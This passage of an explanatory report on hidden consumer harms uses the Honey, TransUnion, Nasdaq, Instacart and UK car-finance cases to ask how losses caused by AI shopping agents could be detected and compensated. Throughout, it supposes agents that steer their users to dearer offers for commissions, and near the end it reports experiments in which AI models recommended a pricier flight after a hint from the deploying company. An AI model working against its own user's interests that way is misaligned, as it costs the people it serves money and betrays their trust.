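All seven of the creators' claims survived, though Freeman has not decided whether the allegations are true. Another judge might have dismissed some of the claims. In a New York case about a similar extension, RetailMeNot, the judge accepted the same kind of statistics but dismissed the computer-fraud claims because shoppers had chosen to use the extension during each purchase.

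According to *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), a page that has been kept up to date, the creators had not settled with PayPal by the end of July and the court had not certified a class. PayPal has paid the creators nothing so far, but they can now demand its internal records. MegaLag says that Honey logged every stand-down decision along with the link the shopper had originally clicked. If those logs survive, they could show which creator lost which commission.

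### TransUnion and the unsent reports

The leading case on standing in class actions began when a car dealer turned away Sergio Ramirez. Law Street Media's *SCOTUS Narrows Class on Standing Basis in 5-4 TransUnion Credit Reporting Case* recounts that a credit check had linked his name to a "terrorist list". The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' names with a US government list and added an alert to the files of people whose names matched. Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185 people with the alert, including himself.

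In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue over the false alerts. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people had standing. The files of the other 6,332 had stayed inside the company during the period in question, so the Court found no concrete harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared those files to a defamatory letter left in its author's desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he argued that the violation of a person's own legal rights had historically been enough for standing.

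Under the ruling, the 1,853 had standing because TransUnion had sent the reports, whether or not they knew about it. A shopper who unknowingly overpays by $4 has lost money, which courts readily accept as a concrete injury. But everyone who seeks damages must have such an injury, and someone must be able to show it. This was simple in *TransUnion* because both sides agreed on whose reports had gone out. If a company keeps no record of the offers its agent passed over, it may be impossible to tell which shoppers overpaid.

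If an agent was built to steer its principal, but the principal happened to get the best price anyway, the principal is in much the same position as the 6,332. That seems right for compensation, since the principal has lost nothing. But it weakens deterrence, because the company exposed everyone to the same risk and will answer only to those who can prove a loss.

Noticing did matter for another part of the case. All 8,185 people complained that TransUnion had sent them badly formatted letters about the alerts, but only Ramirez had standing on this claim, because there was no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters. People who never read what they receive may therefore find it hard to enforce a right to information, and that probably includes most people who use an agent to save time.

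Privacy harms are even harder to pursue in court. Visitors to food bank websites sued over hidden tracking. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions (2026), the court required more than the secret tracking itself: it wanted facts showing that the sites had disclosed "highly offensive" information.

### Waiting for someone to look

MegaLag says Honey began standing down selectively in October 2017, seven years before the video. Victims can lose their claims after such a delay, because the law limits how long they have to sue. The creators argue that the time during which PayPal was hiding what Honey did should not count toward that limit.

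MegaLag's investigation also had advantages that the next one may lack. Honey runs on the user's own computer, so anyone who installs it can watch the cookie change. Many AI agents run mostly on their provider's servers, so an outsider would see what the agent bought but not which offers it rejected or why. The Honey story was also likely to interest more people than a video about an agent that overpays for detergent probably would. Honey had paid for advertisements on about 400 YouTube channels, so some of the victims had promoted the product that was allegedly taking their commissions, and they could tell audiences of millions about it.

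One exposure can lead to others, because people who understand a trick can easily look for it elsewhere. Lawyers soon filed similar suits over extensions from Capital One, Microsoft, Rakuten and Klarna, and Capital One settled in September 2025. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Phia, a newer shopping extension, had taken credit for sales it did not drive.

Stopping the trick has taken longer. In March 2025 Google barred Chrome extensions from inserting affiliate links unless the shopper gets a direct benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey then switched on cash back at nearly all its partner stores, often at rates between 0.1% and 1%, which made it eligible for commissions again at very little cost. When the expert bought the cable nine months after Google's rule, Justin Tech Tips still lost the $2.45. MegaLag kept investigating for more than a year and a half, but few journalists can give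 one company that much attention.

Routine testing by outsiders, like the price comparisons that researchers have run on the grocery service Instacart, would depend less on luck. But the testers would have to pass for ordinary customers, which with Honey meant having an account more than a month old with at least 65,000 points.

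## Nasdaq quotes and Instacart prices: harm found by comparing data

MegaLag could see what Honey was doing by watching a single browser, but some losses don't show up in any one customer's dealings. Anthropic found the losses in *Project Deal* by running the same market four times. Nobody can rerun a real market, but outsiders can compare many real prices from the same moment. Two finance professors did this with the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s, and three American non-profits did it with the grocery service Instacart in 2025.

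### Eighths of a dollar

An investor who bought shares on Nasdaq in those days usually bought them from a securities dealer called a market maker. Each market maker quoted a bid, the price at which it would buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. Much of its income came from the spread, the difference between the two. Nasdaq's screens showed every market maker's quotes, and a small investor's order normally went through at the best quoted price. Most prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

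The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) gives an example with three market makers in the same stock:

| | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker 1 | $19½ | $20¼ |
| Market maker 2 | $19¾ | $20½ |
| Market maker 3 | $20 | $20¾ |

A buyer can get the stock for $20¼, and a seller can get $20 for it. The 25-cent difference between these two best prices is the inside spread, the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it.

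Suppose market maker 1 is keen to sell and would accept $20⅛. An investor who wanted 200 shares would pay $4,025 instead of $4,050. But under an unwritten rule, market makers whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart, like all three in the table, were supposed to quote only in even eighths, which are quarters of a dollar. To quote $20⅛, market maker 1 would first have to narrow its spread below 75 cents, and that would expose it to trades it did not want. So it stays at $20¼, and the investor pays an extra $25.

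That is 12.5 cents a share. (If both the bid and the ask had been free to move, the buyer and the seller might each have lost about 6 cents.) As long as everyone quoted in quarters, the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents.

The investor could not see this. The trade had gone through at the best price on the screen, and the broker's duty of "best execution" required nothing more.

### Seventy stocks out of a hundred

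William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University examined quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple (*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, 1994). If dealers had used all the fractions equally, about half the quotes would have been in odd eighths. Odd eighths were common for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. The amount of trading and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the difference, so tacit collusion among the dealers remained a possibility.

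Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and average inside spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50% (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*). Apple followed on the next trading day. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because more than 100 market makers' representatives had met at the investment bank Bear Stearns on 24 May, mainly to discuss wide spreads.

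The average inside spread on 224 heavily traded stocks that the Department of Justice tracked fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. An investor who traded at the quoted prices therefore saved about 6 cents a share on each trade, or $12 on 200 shares.

As with Honey, people who were supposed to police the market had heard about the problem earlier. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body responsible for Nasdaq, had discussed it in committee in 1990. In a 1992 memo to senior managers, an employee wrote that dealers who tried to narrow spreads came under peer pressure, but admitted having "no hard evidence". *Forbes* reported in August 1993 that dealers screamed down the phone at anyone who "broke the spread". Four months later the average spread was still 44 cents. Unlike the memo and the article, the professors' work provided a count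 that anyone with the same data could repeat.

### The dealers' explanations

The dealers denied colluding. Economists hired by their lawyers concluded that collusion was "extraordinarily unlikely" to explain the pattern, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation*.

One innocent explanation was that traders like round numbers. The economist Lawrence Harris had suggested in 1991 that people negotiate with a coarser set of prices to save time, much as someone selling a house doesn't haggle over the last $10. Christie and Schultz tested this and found that it could not explain such a complete absence of odd eighths.

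In *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, Godek (1996) proposed a better explanation. Brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer, who matched the best price on the screen no matter who had quoted it. A dealer who offered a better price might therefore attract no extra business, and spreads could stay wide without any agreement among dealers. Godek found that stocks' economic characteristics explained which of them had few odd-eighth quotes, and that the pattern was stable over time.

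This arrangement probably did weaken competition, but it has trouble with sudden changes. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took no more than a day, and spreads changed sharply with it. A stock's economic characteristics seldom change that fast. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, looked at stocks that left Nasdaq for another exchange. Spreads dropped at once in those whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. (Barclay was a consultant to the investors who were suing, so both sides had paid experts.)

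*Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) takes a position between the two camps. In its model, competition between dealers does not necessarily push spreads down to cost, and dealers can coordinate by avoiding odd eighths. This seems the most plausible account, in which the market's structure made wide spreads possible and the convention helped keep them wide.

The Department of Justice called the uniform quotes some evidence of an unlawful agreement, "but not conclusive" evidence. To find more, its investigators took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of telephone calls that firms had routinely recorded. In one call, a trader complained to another firm about its employee: "He's trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm." Traders testified that they had learned as beginners to regard quotes like that employee's as unprofessional,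 and others would not trade with firms that kept making them.

The investigators also found that market makers used odd eighths for the same stocks on Instinet, a separate electronic trading system. So they had a use for finer prices, but not on the Nasdaq screen that set what the public paid.

Nobody could say when the convention had begun, and there was no sign that the dealers had met and agreed to it. The department argued that the custom had become an agreement anyway. The dealers settled, so no court decided whether the department was right.

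### A billion dollars and a tape recorder

Lawyers filed class actions immediately after the newspaper reports, before the department opened its investigation. An investor who lost $25 had a negative-value claim, but there were a great many such investors, and some institutions had traded millions of shares. Sweet (1998), in *In re Nasdaq Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation*, approved settlements worth about $1.027 billion, of which the lawyers received 14%. Several states took part informally to ensure fair treatment for individual investors and public pension funds, according to NAAG's *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Investigation Litigation* (2020), a summary by the association of state attorneys general. Distributing the money took years, and in May 2003 Sweet (2003) was still ruling on how to classify one claimant.

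The federal authorities sought changes in conduct. The Department of Justice sued 24 firms in July 1996 and settled with them the same day, without the firms paying anything or admitting wrongdoing. In August the SEC (1996), the federal stock market regulator, censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules. Instead of paying a fine, the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. In its report, the SEC rejected the idea that natural economic forces had produced the convention.

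The regulator also acted against the two-tier market. From January 1997, Nasdaq had to count market makers' quotes on systems such as Instinet when it displayed the best available price (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Small investors could then benefit from prices that the dealers had been showing one another.

The department's settlement required the dealers to monitor their traders' phone calls for up to five years. Each firm had to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its traders' working hours, capped at 70 hours a week. Traders knew about the taping but not when it was happening. If a conversation seemed to break the rules, the firm had ten business days to send the tape to the department. Department officials could also arrive unannounced to listen, or tell a firm to tape a particular trader.

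Dealers had enforced the convention with repeated calls, so even a 3.5% sample gave many chances to catch them. If the sampling is random and the listener recognises every improper call, the chance of catching a trader, calculated as for Honey's diverted sales, is 3.5% for one improper call, 51% for 20 and 83% for 50. The actual chance was probably lower, because the listener worked for the same firm as the trader.

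The order barred investors from using the recordings in private lawsuits and reserved them for the department, the SEC and the industry's own regulators. When the investors' lawyers tried to intervene in the government's case, the department opposed them in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Motion of Plaintiffs*. The taping made future wrongs easier to notice but did little to help victims pursue them.

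This kind of surveillance would be easier with AI agents because their negotiations are usually text, so software could scan every message instead of a sample. Someone would still have to decide who may see the messages and require the companies that run the agents to keep them.

### The same groceries at the same time

Christie and Schultz could work from existing records of Nasdaq quotes. Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America, shows each shopper only that shopper's prices, so anyone who wants to compare prices has to recruit shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, did this with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation, and described the work in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

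In September 2025, volunteers checked Instacart prices in five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room. In each test, the volunteers selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. To keep delivery costs out of the comparison, they chose in-store pick-up or entered the store's address. They then took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything.

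The researchers could use the results of only 193 of the 437 participants. Others had missed a screenshot, picked the wrong size of cereal box or chosen the wrong store.

About three-quarters of the items (74%) had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, some shoppers saw a total of $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93. A box of Wheat Thins crackers at that store had four prices:

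| Price | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

The prices came from experiments. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software tests different prices on customers to see how they respond. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes on any one shopper's items were negligible.

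The researchers checked whether personal data had determined who paid more. Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart made only small differences, none statistically significant. The study had only 193 people spread over five tests, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the result fits Instacart's account that it assigned prices to customers at random.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimated such a household spends on groceries. This figure is probably too high for most families, because it applies to a household that always gets the more expensive basket and would otherwise always get the cheaper one. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the assignments periodically, a family would pay more in some weeks and less in others.

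It is also unclear whether shoppers as a group paid too much. Instacart said most customers see the standard price, and in Seattle most people saw the crackers at $4.89, the highest of the four prices. If that was the standard price, 38% of shoppers got a discount during the test, but if the standard price was $3.99, 92% were overcharged. The screenshots are consistent with both because nobody recorded what the crackers would have cost without the test.

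### What Instacart changed

Instacart told the researchers that only ten retailers were running such tests and that the tests were limited, short-term and random. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged copying Target's public prices and adding a charge for its own costs, and said it had been testing how much to add.

On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that the FTC had demanded information about Eversight. *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025) connects this demand to the scrutiny of Instacart's pricing. Instacart stopped the tests five days later, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart said that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and promised that two families who order the same items from the same store at the same time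 will see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores, and individual promotions continue.

Regulators have mostly asked questions since then. New York's attorney general demanded answers from Instacart in January 2026, as a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) notes, and the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the company in March. On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Walmart and Delta, to explain within 45 days how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study, not an accusation (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had closed an earlier study of the same subject, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026).

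The FTC has also proposed a policy under which companies may break the law if they don't explain when a price is personalised, why, and with what data, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* notes that the agency concedes it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The policy would not cover tests like Instacart's if the company really did assign prices at random, because it would have used no personal data to set them.

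Shoppers have so far received nothing for the price tests. Instacart agreed to a $60 million settlement with the FTC in December 2025, but that case concerned undisclosed fees on deliveries it had advertised as free. As in *Project Deal*, it is hard to say that a shopper who paid $4.89 suffered a legal wrong. The Nasdaq investors could at least allege price-fixing, which US law clearly forbids.

### What a comparison can reveal

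Investigators could find the harm on Instacart by comparing shoppers' prices. Comparing investors with each other would not have worked on Nasdaq, because everyone who traded at the same moment faced the same inflated spread. Christie and Schultz had to compare Nasdaq's quotes with those on other exchanges, where the odd eighths missing from Nasdaq were common.

The same limit applies to AI agents. If an agent steers some of its principals towards a $54 offer and others towards a $50 one, they could discover this by comparing receipts. If it steers all of them to the $54 offer, their receipts will match, and they would need records from people who use a different agent or shop for themselves to detect the steering.

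When customers are shown different prices, only a few need to compare them to notice. Suppose shoppers' agents had checked the price of the Seattle crackers, each with the chances in the table. Two agents would have had a 55% chance of seeing different prices, and five a 91% chance. Measuring the full gap takes more agents, because only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest price. The chance that at least one agent saw it would have been 57% with ten agents and 96% with forty.

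### Could people's agents pool their records?

Agents would be good at the parts of the Instacart test that people found difficult. They can all request a price in the same second, and they don't forget to take screenshots. They could identify products by barcode number to avoid mixing up box sizes. The research team needed an hour of each volunteer's time and still lost more than half of the results, whereas an agent could check a price in the background whenever its principal shops. It could also request prices for things its principal doesn't intend to buy, though shops would have good reason to object if millions of agents did this.

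People would have to agree to share their records, and a grocery history can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. But the pool would need only the product, store, time and price to find a difference, not the shopper's name or the rest of the basket. *TransUnion* requires everyone who seeks damages to have suffered an injury, so each agent would have to keep its principal's full record in case the pool found a loss that the principal needed to prove.

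Companies that provide agents may not want to take part. One that earns commissions from sellers, for example, would help expose its own steering. An independent group such as Consumer Reports would therefore be a better host for the pool. The group would also have to guard against false records, since a shop could submit invented purchases to hide a difference or embarrass a competitor.

Sellers could defeat the comparison more simply by treating agents differently from people. Honey allegedly did something similar, behaving better when a user looked like a tester. A shop that recognised agents could show them all the same price while still testing different prices on people, and some platforms can block agents entirely. The pool would need some human shoppers to check whether people see the same prices as agents.

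An open pool could do harm by helping sellers enforce a pricing convention. Nasdaq dealers easily enforced theirs because everyone's quotes appeared on the same screen, where, the Department of Justice noted, any deviation was immediately obvious. A pool that published prices as they came in would give sellers a similar view of each other's prices, which some of them did not have before. The host should probably keep the records private and publish only its findings, after a delay of some weeks.

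## Car loan commissions in Britain: a regulator orders compensation

The Instacart study relied on volunteers, and a pool of agents' records would also depend on people agreeing to share them. A regulator can instead order companies to hand over their records. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, examined data on 32 million car loans and found that lenders and dealers had widely failed to tell borrowers about commissions. In March 2026 it ordered lenders to pay compensation, which it expects to total £7.5 billion. Lenders don't have to pay yet because three of them have gone to court, as has a group that thinks the compensation is too low.

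### How a dealer earned more from a dearer loan

Car buyers in Britain often get a loan through the dealer, who introduces them to a lender that pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the interest rate and earned a larger commission for a higher rate. About 61% of car loans made between April 2007 and January 2021 involved such an arrangement, according to the FCA's *Respondent's Grounds of Response*, its defence in the court case.

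Suppose someone borrows £10,000 over four years. The lender would accept an annual percentage rate (APR) of 7%, but the dealer sets it at 12%.

| APR | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | £238 | £1,446 |
| 12% | £260 | £2,496 |

The borrower pays about £22 more a month, or £1,050 over the four years. Consumer Voice's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) quotes a similar estimate from the FCA in 2019, that one common type of arrangement could cost the customer around £1,100 in extra interest on a typical £10,000 loan.

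The borrower had the same difficulty as the shopper who paid $54. The paperwork gave the right rate but didn't reveal that the dealer could have offered a lower one. £1,050, unlike the shopper's $4, is well worth a letter of complaint. The main obstacle was that borrowers didn't know they had anything to complain about.

### Did the dealer owe the borrower loyalty?

A company whose AI agent earns commissions from sellers has much the same conflict of interest as these dealers.

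Borrowers argued in court that car dealers who arranged their loans owed them a duty of loyalty and had broken it by taking secret commissions. The Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024, but the Supreme Court largely rejected the argument in August 2025 in *Johnson v FirstRand Bank*. A dealer is trying to sell a car at a profit, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to think that the dealer gives up that aim by offering to find a loan.

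This limits the comparison with AI agents. A shopping agent usually has no goods of its own to sell, and companies advertise agents as working for the user. A duty of loyalty would therefore be easier to justify for an agent than for a car dealer, though the law probably doesn't impose one on agents yet.

One of the three borrowers, Marcus Johnson, won on other grounds, under the Consumer Credit Act, which allows a court to step in when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. Johnson had borrowed £6,399, and the commission came to 55% of everything he was charged for credit. Nobody had told him how large the commission was, or that the dealer had to give FirstRand the first chance to lend to him. The Court ordered FirstRand to pay him the commission with interest.

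Johnson's failure to read the loan documents didn't defeat his claim, because they gave the commission no prominence and lenders can't always expect ordinary customers to study the details. In *TransUnion*, by contrast, people lost a claim about badly formatted letters because there was no evidence that they had opened them. Johnson also didn't have to prove that he would have turned down the loan if he had known about the commission. Both points would help people who use an agent to avoid reading the details.

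Johnson won because of the size of the commission and the dealer's hidden tie to one lender. The dealer had not used its discretion to raise his rate, so his case gave little guidance on what to pay the many borrowers whose rates dealers had raised.

### Who noticed, and when

Since at least 2011, British regulators had told brokers to disclose commissions that might affect their impartiality. The FCA had a similar rule when it took over consumer credit regulation in 2014. In April 2017 it announced a review of car finance, and in March 2019 it reported that some customers were paying significantly more because of how lenders paid dealers. It also found no clear evidence that dealers were following the disclosure rules. It banned discretionary commissions from 28 January 2021.

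The ban did not help people who already had loans. Thousands of them complained to their lenders, which had closed 30,000 complaints by June 2023 and upheld only 1%, or about 300. The FCA now considers 12.1 million agreements eligible for compensation, so about one in 40,000 had led to a successful complaint by then. Even though borrowers had lost hundreds of pounds each, individual complaints posed almost no financial threat to lenders.

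Some borrowers took their complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms without charging the customer. It published two decisions in borrowers' favour on 10 January 2024. One of the lenders challenged the decision against it in the High Court and lost that December.

The day after the ombudsman's decisions, the FCA opened a second review and paused the deadlines for lenders to answer complaints. It examined how eleven lenders, with about two-thirds of the market, had disclosed commissions, then gathered data on 32 million agreements. The pause gave the FCA time to prepare compensation for everyone, including people who had noticed nothing. But it also delayed answers for those who had noticed the harm early. The pause lasted until 31 May 2026, and the FCA's *Legal challenges to motor finance compensation scheme* acknowledges that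 many people had waited more than two years for an answer.

The FCA estimated borrowers' losses by comparing loans on which the dealer could set the rate with loans on which the dealer earned a flat fee. This method, like Christie and Schultz's comparison of Nasdaq with other exchanges, works only if some of the market is free of the practice being studied.

### Who qualifies and for how much

A redress scheme is a programme under which firms compensate customers without each one suing. The FCA can order one under the Financial Services and Markets Act. The final rules, which the FCA (2026) announced on 30 March, cover loans made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024 on which the lender had agreed to pay a commission. A borrower may qualify if nobody disclosed at least one of the following:

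- The dealer could adjust the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan.
- The dealer had to send customers to one lender, or give that lender the right of first refusal.

The rules exclude interest-free loans, commissions of £150 or less (£120 before April 2014), and cases where the dealer could have earned a discretionary commission but didn't. They also exclude the largest 0.5% of loans each year.

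Under the FCA's scheme, lenders must presume that they failed to disclose an arrangement unless they have documents to prove otherwise. The YouTubers who sued over Honey, by contrast, had to argue without seeing PayPal's records that they had lost money. Borrowers normally have six years to bring a claim, but the law allows longer if the lender deliberately concealed something important. Because disclosure was so poor, the FCA doesn't expect lenders to reject many old cases as too late.

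About 90,000 borrowers with cases closest to Johnson's will get the whole commission back with interest. For everyone else, the basic formula is:

compensation = ½ × (commission + estimated loss) + interest

The estimated loss is the extra amount the borrower paid compared with a loan whose APR was 17% lower. This is 17% of the rate, not 17 percentage points, so 12% becomes 9.96%. On the £10,000 loan, the lower rate would have saved about £430. If the commission was £900, the compensation is the average of the two amounts, £665, plus interest. A cap reduces the compensation in around a third of cases.

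The borrower in this example lost £1,050, because the dealer had raised the rate from 7%. If the dealer had raised it from 11%, the loss would have been about £210, but the borrower would still receive £665 because the commission would be the same. At best, the formula is right on average. To be more accurate, the FCA would have to work out what each dealer would otherwise have offered each customer, for loans that go back 19 years.

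The figure for older loans is rougher still. Lenders told the FCA that they had limited data from before April 2014. The FCA had other evidence that the harm was greater then, so it set the reduction for those loans at 21%, roughly the midpoint between 17% and 26%. At 26%, the estimated loss would on average equal the whole commission.

Compensation averages £829 per agreement, or £10 billion for all 12.1 million agreements. The FCA expects a take-up rate of 75%, which would reduce the total to £7.5 billion and leave lenders with the other £2.5 billion. In its original proposal the FCA had assumed 85%, partly because 14% of people in its survey did not intend to claim, according to City AM's *FCA orders lenders to pay £11bn in motor finance compensation*.

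Even 75% may be optimistic, since some court settlements have reached far fewer people. Lenders must contact people who may be due money even if they haven't complained, but those people then have to reply within six months. Many will have moved house since 2007. In *Motor finance redress*, the law firm Macfarlanes advises lenders to check whether they have up-to-date contact details for former customers.

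The FCA expects running the scheme to cost lenders £1.6 billion, or about 21p for each pound of compensation. It estimates that dealing with complaints separately would cost over £6 billion more. The FCA has an interest in making its scheme look good value, but it is plausible that separate handling would cost more, because staff would have to investigate and argue over each complaint. Without the scheme, people who never noticed anything wrong would also be much less likely to get compensation.

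### Too generous or too mean

The three lenders that went to court are the finance arms of Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, and CA Auto Finance, which belongs to the French bank Crédit Agricole. They have asked the Upper Tribunal, which reviews the FCA's redress schemes, to strike down the rules. Mercedes-Benz, which has set aside up to £400 million for compensation, accuses the FCA of deciding the commissions were harmful and then building an approach to support that view, according to FStech's *Lenders accuse FCA of working backwards on £9.1bn redress scheme*. CA Auto Finance argues in its *Reply of the First Applicant* that the FCA has exceeded clear legal limits on its powers.

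The lenders' objection to a formula is reasonable, because the Supreme Court said that whether a relationship is unfair depends heavily on the facts of each case, and the FCA applies one set of presumptions to millions of cases. Lenders can rebut some of these presumptions. For example, if the problem was a high commission or a tie, a lender can show that the dealer couldn't have found the customer a lower rate elsewhere. It can't use this defence where the dealer had discretion over the rate. The FCA replies that Parliament gave it the job of designing such schemes, and that the lenders' reading of the law would in practice rule out any scheme for car loans.

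Consumer Voice, which informs people about compensation claims, is also challenging the rules, saying the scheme underpays borrowers by at least £4.6 billion. Part of the dispute is about interest. The scheme pays the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point, with a minimum of 3% a year, while Consumer Voice wants 8%, the rate the High Court accepted in the ombudsman case. If a lender had owed the borrower in the example £665 for eight years, the interest would be about £160 at 3% and £426 at 8%.

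Consumer Voice also argues that many more borrowers should get the full commission back, and that the FCA lacked evidence for its flat 17% and 21% figures. It says the FCA reduced the payments because it gave too much weight to protecting the car finance market. The FCA did try to balance the interests of borrowers and lenders, and a judge hearing one borrower's claim would have less reason to do so. Borrowers who expect more from a judge can still decline the scheme and sue.

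In its defence, the FCA points out that the two sides are attacking the scheme for opposite reasons. This doesn't show that the amount is right, because it could be too high for some borrowers and too low for others, as in the example of the two dealers.

### A quarrel over motives

The FCA also argues that Consumer Voice has no standing to bring its challenge. It describes Consumer Voice as a for-profit company with net assets of £3,698 in January 2025 and says the company has not properly explained who is funding the case. The law firm Courmacs Legal is representing Consumer Voice for free. Courmacs says it has more than 1.6 million clients in consumer claims and other litigation, specialises in car finance, and has commissioned research from Consumer Voice. The FCA suggests that delaying the scheme could send more borrowers, and so more fees, to Courmacs.

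Consumer Voice says it has no commercial interest in the outcome, according to Car Dealer Magazine. It has accused the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, of threatening it with adverse consequences during a call in April, hours before the deadline for legal challenges. The FCA told the *Guardian* that it did not recognise this description of the call, International Adviser reports.

Claims firms do have a reason to keep people from claiming compensation for free. According to an FCA factsheet, using one could cost borrowers up to 36% of their compensation. Someone who pays that fee needs an award of about £1,295 to keep £829, which the average borrower would get by claiming for free. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) reports that the regulator has had 800 misleading advertisements removed or changed, and that more than 28,000 people have been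 able to leave contracts with claims firms without paying.

A firm that takes a share of the compensation has a reason to look for people who don't know they have a claim. Lenders' 99% rejection rate suggests that they had no such reason.

The FCA is right to want to know who is paying for the case, and it accepts that a commercial motive isn't objectionable in itself. But Consumer Voice's motives have no bearing on whether 17% is the right number, and somebody has to be able to challenge a regulator that sets compensation too low. An ordinary borrower, who might gain a few hundred pounds from a successful challenge, would have had to read a 584-page policy statement and file within 28 days, the time limit the FCA insisted on. A borrower's challenge is therefore another negative-value claim, this time against the regulator.

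The FCA says that official consumer bodies would be better placed to sue. None of them sued, and the consumer group Which? called the scheme a "major milestone". They may think the terms are fair. They may also have decided that an imperfect scheme was better than a long delay. That would be a sensible choice, but it leaves the FCA's arithmetic untested.

### Suspended payments and a data error

In July 2026 the tribunal suspended the rules on payment, on terms the FCA had agreed with all four challengers. Lenders must still gather data and tell some people that they are owed nothing. In October the tribunal allowed more time for expert witnesses and for the FCA to explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027.

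If the scheme survives and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027. If the tribunal overturns it, a revised scheme could delay compensation until 2028 or later, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026). The FCA might instead tell lenders to handle complaints individually, which would mostly help people who have already noticed the harm.

On 26 November 2026 the FCA disclosed that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% figure. It apologised and said the correction would probably be less than one percentage point in either direction, with an average effect of under £10 per agreement (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). Even at £10 for each of the 12.1 million agreements, the total would be £121 million, a little over 1% of the compensation.

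The FCA asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers. The regulator had supported early offers that matched the scheme, but customers who accept one give up any further claim, according to Wraight's *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* (2026). Anyone who accepted too little because of the error might have no way to get the rest.

Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that the FCA found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges. The lawsuits that are delaying compensation therefore also led to a more accurate calculation. Borrowers could not have found the error themselves because they didn't have the data.

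### What the power to demand records is worth

The FCA compared millions of loans, which no borrower or monitoring agent could have done. It could also make lenders look for customers who had never complained.

The FCA has been much quicker to stop the harm than to compensate people for it. Its ban took effect less than four years after it announced its first review, but compensation will have taken about ten years even if the scheme survives. Regulators who suspect that a company's agent is steering people should probably stop the practice before they work out how much each person lost.

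They would also need the right records. A lender has to track a loan for years to collect the payments, but a company that runs a shopping agent may have no reason to keep the offers its agent rejected. Without a record of those offers, a regulator might have to settle for a figure like the FCA's 21%.

A scheme like this would be a poor way to return very small losses. The £1.6 billion in running costs is about £132 per eligible agreement. That is tolerable when the average payment is £829, but far too much when an agent has cost each person $4. For losses that small, a regulator would do better to order the company to refund everyone's card automatically, with no letters or claim forms, even if some people got a little more or less than they had lost.

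## The draft AI AGENT Act: loyalty duties and records for shopping agents

A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would require companies to keep records of what their shopping agents do, even if the companies have no other reason to. It would also forbid agents from profiting at their users' expense. In experiments, many AI models have recommended the more expensive of two flights after only a hint from the company deploying them.

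### A flight at twice the price

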